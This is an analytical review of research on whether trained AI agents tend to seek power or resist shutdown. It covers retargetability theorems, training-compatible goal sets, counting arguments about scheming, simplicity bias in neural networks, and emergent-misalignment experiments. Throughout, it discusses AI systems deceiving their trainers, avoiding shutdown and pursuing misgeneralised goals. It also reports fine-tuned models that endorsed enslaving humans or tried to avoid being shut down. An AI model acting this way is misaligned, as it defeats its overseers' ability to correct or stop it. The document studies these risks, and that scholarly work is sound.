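Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision-maker as a rule that takes a parameter θ and chooses between two sets of outcomes, *A* and *B*. The parameter could be a utility function, the rewards in a training environment or a number. Roughly, the rule is retargetable from *A* to *B* if rearranging the parameter can turn any choice of *A* into a choice of *B*.

In their simplest example, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the rule picks *A* if the number is 1 and *B* otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice from *A* to *B*, and the rule picks *B* for five of the six settings. Another of their rules, which they call "stubborn", always picks *A*. No swap can change its choice, so it isn't retargetable.

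For the general definition, let Θ be the set of parameters under consideration, and let *f*(*B* | θ) be the probability that the rule picks an outcome in *B*. The rule is *n*-fold retargetable from *A* to *B* if, for each θ, there are *n* permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every member of θ's orbit that favours *A* into one that favours *B*.
- The new parameters are still in Θ.
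- Different permutations never produce the same new parameter, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 says that every orbit within Θ then satisfies

$$\left|\{\theta':f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\right|\;\ge\;n\,\left|\{\theta':f(B\mid\theta')<f(A\mid\theta')\}\right|.$$

The proof extends the earlier pairing argument. Every setting that favours *A* now has *n* partners that favour *B*, and no two settings share a partner. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the settings in each orbit therefore favour *B* or are tied. "Most" now refers to equally weighted permutations of a parameter, and the parameter doesn't have to represent anything the agent wants.

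A rule can count as retargetable even if nobody can steer it. The definition restricts only the parameter settings that favour *A*, so a rule with no such settings meets it automatically. One example in the paper ignores its parameter and picks an outcome at random, which favours *B* whenever *B* has more outcomes.

### Several copies of the smaller set

The 2021 paper left open whether more symmetries produce a stronger tendency. Under the theorem, the guaranteed margin grows with the number of copies. If *B* contains *n* separate copies of *A*, and the swaps that produce the copies leave the full set of options unchanged, *B* has a margin of at least *n* to one for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. In the example with shutdown and nine other endings, staying on wins or ties for at least 90% of every orbit. In the environment with two rooms, shutdown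 is one of four states where the agent can remain forever, so avoiding it gives the highest average reward for at least three quarters of every orbit. With uniform draws, the actual figure was about 76%.

In his dissertation, Turner describes this result as showing that a larger share of parameter settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake. "More power" here means more copies of the smaller set. The result is about how common power-seeking is among parameter settings, not how strong it is.

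Turner and Tadepalli compare several decision rules in a version of Pac-Man that ends when a ghost kills Pac-Man or when he reaches a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. The table also includes the random and stubborn rules.

| Decision rule | Fruit more likely | Tie | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best ending | 4 | 0 | 2 |
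| Pick the worst ending | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Prefer better endings, with some randomness | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick at random among all endings | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

An agent that always picks the worst ending avoids the ghost exactly as often as one that picks the best. The majority therefore depends on there being two fruit endings and one death, with a rule that treats the three alike apart from their utilities. It can't depend on survival helping the agent get what it wants. This makes the theorem very general but takes it further from Bostrom's claim, which was about things that help agents achieve their goals.

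### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

The paper's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is difficult for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli begin with the player's first move, which can be up, down, left, right or a jump. Suppose an agent takes the move with the highest immediate reward. If it goes down, swapping the reward for down with that of any of the other four moves makes the agent choose that move instead. The agent therefore chooses a move other than down for at least four fifths of the orderings of any five different rewards.

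They prove a similar result for a simple learning algorithm. Over 100 trials, it usually repeats the move with the highest estimated reward, but explores with probability ε. It then settles on the move that it estimates is best. Its chance of finding the move that really is best is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{100}.$$

The proof treats this as close to 1, which requires enough exploration. The bound is 92% if ε is 0.1, but only 22% if ε is 0.01.

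As with the lamp, the prediction depends on whether the rewards are attached to moves or to outcomes. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down. Most permutations of the rewards for moves lead the player to do something else and die, but most permutations of the rewards for where it ends up lead it to go down and survive, because it can reach more outcomes by surviving. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, and less useful in practice.

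Turner and Tadepalli next consider whether the agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. Suppose it can bring about whichever final screen has the highest reward. If it can reach at least *n* times as many screens only by leaving as it can without leaving, then at most one in *n* + 1 members of each orbit strictly favours staying. If *n* is 100, that is about 1%. They argue that the ratio is very large, since leaving gives access to more rooms, scores and combinations of items, but they don't count the screens. The result also describes an ideal planner that can search every sequence of 1,000 moves.

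A reward that gives each screen its own value would look like random noise to a person, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider rewards that add up a fixed weight for each item the player is carrying at the end. The player can get a key in the first room but has to leave that room to get a sword, a torch or an amulet. If the weights are positive and the agent maximises its reward, swapping the key's weight with each of the other three shows that these rewards favour leaving by at least three to one.

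For full reinforcement learning algorithms, the argument is mostly informal. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, scored zero on this game in published experiments, so Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached the first key. If so, changing the items' weights would not change what it learned, and nobody could retarget it away from the first room this way. They then imagine an algorithm that has learned to reach both the key and a sword a few rooms away. They argue that if it stays for the key, swapping the two weights will make it leave for the sword.

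That example does not need the swap. Their list of what the player can carry after exploring those rooms includes a key and a sword together. With positive weights, having both is always better than having only the key, so an agent that maximised this reward would leave under every setting.

Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which explores much better than DQN, to be more retargetable than DQN, but they don't test this. They also exclude the case where every weight is zero. They say that policies learned without a reward signal tend to stay in the first room, and that permuting a list of zeros changes nothing. The algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some behaviours rather than others, then determines the result, even though leaving that room would make far more outcomes reachable.

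From these examples, they speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method can train agents for many different tasks. They predict that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning would then produce agents that seek power under most settings of the reward function. The theorem would support this prediction if permuting the rewards reliably redirected such agents' behavior, but the paper shows this only for much simpler decision-makers.

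### Who chooses the parameters

Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and Thorstad criticises theorems that ignore their judgement, calling them "designer-neutral". Retargetability can even make the designers' job easier. Suppose rewarding any one of ten endings reliably trains an agent to bring it about, and one of those endings is shutdown. Nine of the ten rewards produce an agent that stays on, but developers who want the agent to accept shutdown can pick the tenth. If they make a mistake 10% of the time, and each mistake picks one of the ten rewards at random, 9% of their agents will stay on. The theorem is useful for estimating where random mistakes lead, but it doesn't help with estimating how common mistakes are, or with mistakes that all tend in one direction.

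The theorem allows for some settings being more plausible than others, because Θ can leave out settings nobody would use. But the permutations must then stay within Θ. If Θ contains only reward functions that favour accepting shutdown, any permutation that made the agent stay on would lead outside Θ, so the theorem doesn't apply.

*B*'s share also depends on how the settings are listed. Suppose the rule with six settings gets four more, numbered 7 to 10, and picks *A* for all of them. It still chooses between the same two outcomes, but *B*'s share falls from five sixths to a half. Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that the paper as a whole covers a wider class of decision rules than the 2021 theorems, but that "tends to" still describes objectives across an orbit, not any particular agent.

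### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar, who were both at DeepMind, start from the objection that training shapes an agent's goals. They assume that the agent learns a goal equivalent to a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. They then define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's behaviour in training would be optimal:

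$$G_T=\{\theta:\text{in every state seen in training, the agent's action is optimal for }\theta\}.$$

In the video game CoinRun, an agent was trained with a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so either getting the coin or reaching the end could have been the goal behind the agent's behaviour. When researchers later put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation: an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, even though it received correct feedback in training.

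Training reveals little about the rewards for states the agent never saw. Suppose the agent saw ten states in training and encounters ten different ones after deployment. A goal has to explain what the agent did in the first ten. If the two groups are completely separate, rearranging the rewards for the second group doesn't affect how well the goal explains the training data. So the compatible set contains all of these rearrangements, and the retargetability theorem can apply within it.

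Krakovna and Kramar use this to analyse an agent that can accept shutdown in a new situation. Shutdown leads to a final state, which gives its reward once. The agent can instead go to a recurrent state, which it can keep returning to. Let *V* be the expected number of visits the agent can make to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can enter the state at once and stay there, *V* is 10. If getting there takes ten steps, *V* is above 1 only when γ is above about 0.82.

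Suppose shutdown is optimal under some compatible goal, and that *V* is greater than 1 for one of the recurrent states. If *r*ₒ is the reward for shutdown and *r* is the reward for the recurrent state, then, apart from ties,

$$r_o\ge Vr>r.$$

After the two rewards are swapped, returning to the recurrent state is worth at least *Vr*ₒ and shutdown is worth only *r*, so the agent does better by staying on. If *n* recurrent states have *V* greater than 1, there are *n* such swaps, so staying on is at least as good as shutting down for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%, the same as for goals not shaped by training.

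### What the result assumes

To get from this count to a prediction about trained agents, Krakovna and Kramar make several assumptions, most of which they list as simplifications for future work to relax:

- The agent learns a goal in training and acts optimally for that goal in the new situation.
- Training selects the goal at random from the compatible set, with a uniform distribution.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
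- No reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about later rewards for at least one recurrent state to have *V* above 1.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The main improvement over the earlier theorems is that the count now reflects the agent's training. If the assumptions hold, developers can't rule out resistance to shutdown by observing perfect behaviour in training. However, the result brings back the optimality assumption that Turner and Tadepalli had dropped. Clark says the result moves the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training, without removing it.

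The last assumption also needs a counterpart in the other direction. Suppose an agent could have left its training environment through a door but never did. With γ at 0.9, staying gave it a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 10. Behind the door, it could choose between shutdown, with a reward of 5, and a recurrent state with a reward of 0.2. Going through the door would have been worth about 5, so this goal is compatible with the agent's behaviour. But if we swap the rewards for shutdown and the recurrent state, going through the door becomes worth more than 40. An agent with the new goal would have gone through, so the new goal is outside the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar's argument therefore works best when someone moves the agent into a separate environment, as when a tester loads a new CoinRun level.

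The ban on negative rewards matters because shutdown gives its reward only once. Suppose the agent can either shut down or immediately enter one of nine recurrent states, with γ again at 0.9. If all ten rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times the highest of the others, which has a probability of one in ten billion. If the draws are between −1 and 0, shutdown is best about 65% of the time, because it ends the losses. Subtracting 1 from every reward therefore makes shutdown the best option in most draws instead of almost none. It would not change which option is best if all the options lasted equally long.

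The most important assumption is that the distribution is uniform. A uniform distribution exists when rewards have an upper limit, but it treats the new shutdown state and the new recurrent states alike. It also assumes that what the agent learned about one state is no evidence about how it values a separate, unseen one.

Developers might train an agent to accept shutdown in a thousand situations, then place it in a state it has never seen, where the off switch looks the same. Under the uniform distribution, its training has no bearing on how much it values being switched off there. CoinRun is evidence against this assumption. The agent ran to the end of new levels, which it would have had no particular reason to do if it had valued their states at random.

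An observer who expects some generalisation will reach a different estimate. Suppose they give 80% credence to the agent carrying over its habit of accepting shutdown, and 20% to it having a randomly chosen compatible goal, which has a 90% chance of favouring staying on. They should then put the chance of it staying on at 18%. If they instead give the 80% to the agent carrying over a habit of finishing tasks at all costs, the estimate rises to 98%. Both habits could fit the same training data if no task conflicted with shutdown.

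Clark tries to do without a distribution over goals. He argues that any agent whose goal requires it to operate for some time has an incentive to make human intervention less likely if three conditions hold: it treats its goal as settled, its goal doesn't depend on the welfare of the people who could intervene, and it doesn't expect their intervention to correct any mistakes. Clark acknowledges that an incentive of unknown size isn't a prediction, and that people disagree about how common agents with settled goals are. Saying how many trained agents meet his conditions still requires some measure.

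## Whether training draws goals at random

Krakovna and Kramar assumed that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit an agent's behaviour. Many people who expect advanced AI systems to seek power rely on a similar assumption without stating it. Whether the assumption holds depends on how neural networks learn, which researchers can partly measure.

### The counting argument about training

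The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. Many different goals would lead an agent to do well in training.
2. Most of those goals favour gaining power, or deceiving people in order to gain it later.
3. Training will therefore probably produce an agent with one of those goals.

The conclusion needs a further premise about the measure. Let *G* be a finite set of goals that fit the training data. The probability that matters is

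$$\Pr(\text{favours power})=\sum_{g\in G\,:\,g\text{ favours power}}\Pr(g\mid\text{training}).$$

The probability that training produces a goal that favours power equals the share of such goals in *G* if training is equally likely to produce each goal, but it can be very different otherwise. Suppose *G* contains one goal for each of the ten endings in the shutdown example, so nine of the ten goals favour staying on. If training is 81 times as likely to produce the goal that favours shutdown as any one of the others, the probability that the agent will prefer to stay on is only 10%.

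Carlsmith's report on scheming discusses a version of the argument about deception. A schemer behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate an agent to do this, such as making paperclips or proving theorems. An agent that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. According to the "strict" counting argument, there are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial probability until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

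### The same argument applied to overfitting

A neural network computes its outputs using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers usually train it by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each meant to reduce the network's errors on a sample of the training data. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones.

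In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope point out that a counting argument would also imply that training nearly always produces a network that overfits, which usually doesn't happen in practice. More functions overfit than generalise, because a network that generalises well has to give fairly specific answers to new examples, while one that overfits can give almost any answers.

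Belrose and Pope's main example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set had 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. The trained networks generalised to new problems, whereas a function drawn uniformly at random from this set would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. Belrose and Pope also report that wider networks usually generalise better, whereas the counting argument implies that larger networks should generalise worse because they can represent more functions.

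Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that generalise badly. They changed the training objective to reward a network for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks got nearly all of the training data right but less than 53% of the test data, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on the test data, although there were many bad solutions close to it in parameter space.

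This is strong evidence against treating all functions that fit the data as equally likely. Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Justifying such a low number requires evidence that training tends to avoid schemers, not just a refutation of an argument for scheming. Carlsmith replied that if Belrose and Pope have such evidence, they should argue for it directly.

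Belrose and Pope do give some evidence of this kind. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that nobody can stop it. They also argue that scheming takes long chains of reasoning, which would be hard to implement because deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that anyone worried about very capable AI already assumes that training has produced an ability to plan and deceive. That ability may be unlikely in a random network, but that is little evidence of how a network that has it will use it.

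Carlsmith also defended giving some weight to a count when nothing better is available. If all we know about Bob's dinner is that most of the restaurants nearby are Chinese, it's reasonable to think he probably went to a Chinese restaurant, unless we learn that he hates Chinese food. Similarly, before anyone had trained large networks, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability. We now know that networks usually generalise, so the remaining question is what that implies about goals.

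### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the modern idea of scheming, agreed that counting functions doesn't work and said he had always meant to count the ways of implementing them. His example is a set of data points that lie on a line. Only one function is the line, while many functions memorise the points, since they can predict anything elsewhere. But many programs compute the line, because one can add comments or other unused code to the shortest program that does.

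Suppose that programs are 1,000 bits long, that the line takes 100 bits to describe and a list of the points takes 600, and that the remaining bits can be anything. Then 2⁹⁰⁰ programs compute the line and at most 2⁴⁰⁰ begin with the list, even if we count every possible prediction about new points. Programs that compute the line outnumber those that begin with the list by about 10¹⁵⁰ to one. If we count programs, we should therefore expect learners to generalise, which removes the conflict with the evidence on overfitting.

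Byrnes argued that this kind of counting still favours schemers. There are very many goals other than helpfulness, and a program is shorter if it takes its goal from whatever random bits follow the words "the goal is" than if it specifies helpfulness. In his view, the claim that schemers are more numerous and the claim that they are simpler make the same point.

We can put this in a formula. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes *h* bits. A schemer can use whatever goal the leftover bits happen to describe, but needs *s* bits of extra machinery to plan and deceive. The ratio of schemers to programs with the intended goal is then

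$$2^{\,h-s}.$$

If *h* is 30, schemers are about 1,000 times as common when *s* is 20, and about a thousandth as common when *s* is 40. Nobody knows the value of either *h* or *s*. Byrnes's point that capable systems need most of the machinery for planning anyway is a reason to think *s* may be small. But he accepts that deception also takes extra computation, because the agent has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. This is some evidence against scheming, although he thinks it could be very weak.

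Even the meaning of "simple" is unclear. Carlsmith complains that discussions of this topic are often vague about it, and notes that Hubinger means the length of the code needed to write an algorithm. Belrose and Pope reply that if the programming language gives short codes to whatever training is likely to produce, "simpler" just means "more likely", and we can't use intuitions about simplicity to judge what is more likely. Belrose later said that by simplicity she definitely doesn't mean the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical way of weighting hypotheses by program length. Hubinger would be happy to count settings of a real network's parameters instead, but thinks nobody understands them well enough to do this effectively.

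Once goals have different weights, it's also unclear how much counting them adds to the argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is between about 0.57 and 0.63. Similarly, in the game CoinRun, an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. When researchers moved the coin in about 2% of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though countless strange goals also fitted the new training data.

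Byrnes replied that agents like the one in CoinRun can't scheme. Their goals have to lead directly to good behaviour in training, so better training data rules out more alternative goals. An agent that understands it is in training can behave well for the sake of almost any goal, so more data about its behaviour rules out very few. Evidence that networks generalise well is therefore more reassuring about systems that can't scheme than about those that can.

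Some defenders of counting say that we don't need the right measure, because friendly goals would be rare under almost any natural one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies Bertrand's paradox to AI goals, and its author responded that this is itself a counting argument, one that counts ways of measuring goals instead of goals. In the author's example from biology, perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse also produce legs, but evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs. A process like evolution can therefore make a rare property common. The example shows that the rarity of friendly goals among possible networks isn't enough to predict what training will produce, though it doesn't show that training will make them common.

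### How a network's parameters favour simple functions

Part of a training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others, comes from the network itself, before any training, because many different parameter settings can compute the same function. If *M* is the map from parameters to functions, and we draw the parameters θ at random, the probability of getting function *f* is

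$$P(f)=\Pr\big(M(\theta)=f\big).$$

A tiny network can illustrate this. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b>0$$

and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions from the four input combinations to 0 or 1. If we draw the three parameters independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the network outputs 1 for every input about 28% of the time and 0 for every input about 28% of the time. These two constant functions make up an eighth of the list but more than half of the probability. Another two functions, which depend on whether the inputs differ, never occur, because no setting of the parameters computes them.

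Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a larger version of this, using a network with seven binary inputs. These allow 128 input combinations and 2¹²⁸ functions. Some functions came up repeatedly, whereas a billion random draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice if all were equally likely. The functions that recurred had outputs that a compression algorithm could describe briefly. Complex functions were less likely by many orders of magnitude.

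Random draws are not training, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. For functions that fit a training set *S*, they estimated

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{f'\text{ fits }S}P(f')},$$

which is how often random parameters would produce *f* if we kept only the draws that fit the data. They compared this with how often gradient descent found *f*, and the two were strongly correlated across a range of networks and datasets. The remaining differences depended on details such as the training settings. These results suggest that networks generalise mainly because simple functions take up more of the parameter space, and less because of anything special about gradient descent.

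In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), published in *Nature Communications*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of this bias. The number of functions that take *K* bits to describe roughly doubles with each extra bit. In the networks that learned well, the probability of each such function roughly halved with each extra bit, so the bias towards simplicity cancelled out the greater number of complex functions. Networks with a weaker bias could still fit the training data but generalised worse. The counting argument for overfitting goes wrong because it considers the growing number of functions but leaves out the bias.

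In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) tried to measure volume in trained networks, including language models. They start from a network's parameters and estimate the size of the surrounding region in which its behaviour stays about the same. The regions around networks that generalised badly were smaller than those around networks that generalised well. In principle, the same method could compare a schemer with an honest system, but it measures only the region around a single network. Finding the total volume of all schemers would also require knowing how many of these regions there are.

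None of these experiments involved an agent deciding whether to seek power. Most of the networks classified images or strings of bits, and we can't infer from a bias towards simple functions from inputs to labels which goals have simple implementations. Suppose operators train an agent to accept shutdown, but only ask it to shut down after it has finished a task. It could learn to accept shutdown whenever they ask, or only when it has finished the task. Both rules are simple and fit the data, but they lead to opposite choices if the operators interrupt a task. Which rule takes up more of the parameter space may depend on what the network has already learned about operators and tasks.

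### Whether a trained system has a goal to draw

A measure over goals is useful for prediction only if goals explain what trained systems do. Belrose and Pope doubt "goal realism", their term for the idea that an underlying goal explains an agent's behaviour. They contrast it with "goal reductionism", which treats talk of goals as a way of classifying patterns in behaviour. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to the most fundamental variables in an explanation. On that view, if a network had a separate slot for its goal, one might treat the slot's contents as random. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce such a slot, because a system that could pursue any goal would have to keep a lot of information that its actual goal doesn't require.

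They add that even an explicit objective inside a system may not act like a goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If it searched through enough plans, it might pick one that has staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, because such a plan would exploit the classifier's mistakes. It would have no particular tendency to blackmail the hospital's administrator, since the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and there is no reason to expect it to give blackmail an especially low score.

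The example shows that searching for high scores doesn't always lead to power-seeking, but some systems do behave as though they had goals. We can predict a chess program's moves in new positions better by assuming it is trying to win than by consulting a list of its past moves. Belrose has said that she and Pope didn't mean to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. The case for convergence applies to any system that reliably finds new ways to bring about some outcome, whether or not it has a separate slot for its goal.

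Turner now also rejects the use of counting arguments to predict what training will produce. He argues that reward isn't what trained policies optimise. In a common type of reinforcement learning, each update to the parameters θ has the form

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here α sets the size of the update, and *A* measures how much better things went than expected after the agent took action *a* in state *s*. If *A* is positive, the update makes that action more likely in similar states. Reward therefore controls how strongly training reinforces whatever the agent just did. An agent that receives a reward for accepting shutdown might come to care about obeying its operators, or it might only develop a habit of pressing a certain button. It could also come to care about reward itself, though the update rule doesn't imply that it will. Turner thinks the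 best argument for this possibility is that human brains use a form of reinforcement learning and people often care about something close to their own rewards.

In Turner's 2021 theorems, the reward function is the goal that the agent optimally pursues, whereas in training it is a tool for changing the agent. Even if most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that training with most reward functions would produce agents that do. Turner now considers both of his power-seeking papers to be counting arguments that are irrelevant to this question, and says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems. His criticism applies less directly to the second paper, which doesn't assume that agents optimise reward, but that paper also needs a premise about which settings training will involve.

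He argues only that scaling up language models, with light training on human feedback, is unlikely to produce schemers. He excludes systems that developers train to be autonomous agents, and he worries about people giving such systems large projects. Many developers now use reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks, so the exclusion covers an important part of current practice.

### Which values an agent could easily have had

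Thorstad objects that permuting an agent's values doesn't tell us how the agent will behave, because it acts on its actual values. He thinks the theorems are most naturally about luck, but he denies they show that an agent that prefers shutdown is lucky to do so. The argument for luck is that most permutations of the agent's values favour staying on, and slightly different training could have given it one of those instead.

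Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone with those values swapped would think robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. A few people may have values like that, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have been one of them. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts give a crime the highest value. Adding another 96 crimes would raise that share to 99%, but Thorstad would be no more likely to commit one.

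The example works because we know a lot about how people acquire their values. Parents and schools teach children not to rob people, and most children have some sympathy for others to begin with. A defender of counting can reply that we know much less about trained networks, so a permutation that is absurd for Thorstad may be a real possibility for an AI system. This reply is most plausible for situations that training didn't cover, whereas Thorstad's upbringing did cover robbery, at least in general terms. If nothing in training affects how an agent values two new outcomes, there may be no reason to expect it to prefer the one its developers would prefer.

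Thorstad accepts that goals sometimes misgeneralise. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves and collected them while ignoring the chests. But he expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from more varied data. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, on the grounds that this would cause unnecessary harm.

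That answer shows that the model could recognise a harmful way of pursuing a badly specified goal, which earlier systems couldn't do. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do if it had the power to act, since a scheming model would give the same answer. Thorstad's main point doesn't depend on the model's answer. To show that an agent could easily have had different values, one has to describe a change in its training that would have produced them. Researchers could do this in CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few levels was enough to change what the agent pursued. Nobody has described such a change for most permutations of a real system's values.

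### Goals learned from human text

Language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. To do this well, a model has to represent many kinds of characters and their aims. Later training makes it act as one of these characters, usually a helpful assistant. If its goals come from this source, drawing utilities at random is a poor description of how it gets them. A better description might be based on which characters are common in the text and which of them later training brings out.

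Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge. He thinks living things have their own goals because they have to keep themselves alive, and natural selection has shaped them to do so. Language models produce outputs for other people and get their goals from users' prompts, so in his view they have no drive to survive or dominate. He also argues that no physical computer could evaluate every possible action against a realistic utility function, so intelligence needs values to narrow the search. He concludes that the usual case for instrumental convergence doesn't apply.

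The argument is theoretical, and it doesn't rebut Omohundro's. Omohundro's chess robot had no biological drive to survive either, only a goal that it couldn't achieve while switched off. An agent that gets its goal from a user's prompt could reason in the same way. It also wouldn't have to evaluate every possible action to notice that money or computing power would help, since people notice this without doing so. Absorbing human values could also make an agent want to survive, because most people do. But training on human text plausibly makes some of the stranger goals in the cube much less likely.

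Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject even that much reassurance. They argue that current training methods would give powerful AI systems preferences very different from human ones, and support this with an analogy to evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they offer no theory that can be tested with data. Experiments on fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) provide some relevant data, but on models much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

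Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful advice and said that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. So the model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code, not just from the code itself.

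In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the models. They found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to types of character, including a "toxic" one that strongly affected whether a model gave misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the misalignment.

These results are hard to reconcile with independent draws. Vast numbers of functions fit 6,000 examples of insecure code, and nearly all of them would combine bad code with unrelated behaviour elsewhere. But the models changed in a coherent way, as if training had made one familiar kind of character more likely. This supports Belrose and Pope's claim that networks are more likely to learn some of the functions that fit their data than others. The results are less reassuring about power, because a small amount of training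 on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour in many unrelated situations.

Some of those changes affect whether a model resists shutdown. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of exploiting flaws in the grading of harmless tasks, such as writing poems or simple functions. One of the models, GPT-4.1, went on to fantasise about establishing a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down, although the examples involved neither. Counting the endings available to the model wouldn't have predicted this change, because the fine-tuning didn't add or remove any.

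## The tasks developers want done

Developers train AI systems for tasks that people will pay for, and hardly anyone would pay for an agent with random utilities for ten endings. A more realistic version of the claim about most goals would count tasks by how much people use AI systems for them. Let *w*ₜ be the amount of use that task *t* gets. Let *F*ₜ be 1 if a given subgoal is worth pursuing for the sake of that task, and 0 if it isn't. The prevalence of the subgoal is then

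$$\frac{\sum_t w_t F_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

If "most goals" means most of the tasks developers want done, it refers to a frequency among things people actually do, which is more relevant to arguments about catastrophe than the volume of a cube. But that frequency still depends on how we measure use. Suppose that out of every 1,000 requests, 900 are questions that take a minute each and 100 are projects that take 100 hours each, and that getting more computing power is worthwhile only for the projects. If we count requests, that subgoal is worthwhile for 10% of them. If we count operating time, the projects take up 10,000 of 10,015 hours, so the share is over 99%.

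### Why useful tasks call for planning

Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that many of the tasks people care about require choosing actions by predicting their effects. His examples include selling profitable products, running scientific experiments and achieving political or military goals. All of them involve gathering information, dealing with people and managing resources. An agent that understands the world well enough to do these tasks could also work out what it would gain from more computing power, or what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

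An agent with a short-term objective has less reason to seek power because it has less time to use what it gains. Carlsmith thinks limiting agents to such objectives might help, but he expects people to also want to automate long-term tasks, such as running factories and companies. He also thinks training on tasks with many steps will tend to produce agents that care about the long term.

A company could instead divide a long task among several systems. In one of Carlsmith's examples, one system generates business plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into smaller jobs. Together the four plan how to maximise earnings, although none of them is individually trying to do so. People could do some of these jobs and check the rest, but Carlsmith expects competition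 to push companies to replace those people with faster systems.

These arguments give people reasons to build agents that plan, but they don't establish how much those agents would gain by taking power that their users haven't given them. Carlsmith is also cautious about which tasks need planning, because past predictions that AI systems would need the same abilities humans use for a task have often been wrong.

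### Limits that come with a request

Requests to AI systems come with unstated limits, such as a reasonable budget, the law and the user's right to change their mind. A competent system should understand these limits, just as a builder hired to renovate a kitchen doesn't have to be told not to steal to pay for materials. Thorstad accepts that goals could go badly wrong if developers had to write them into agents as simple instructions. But he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent system would need to get its goals that way, given that current language models already understand morality fairly well.

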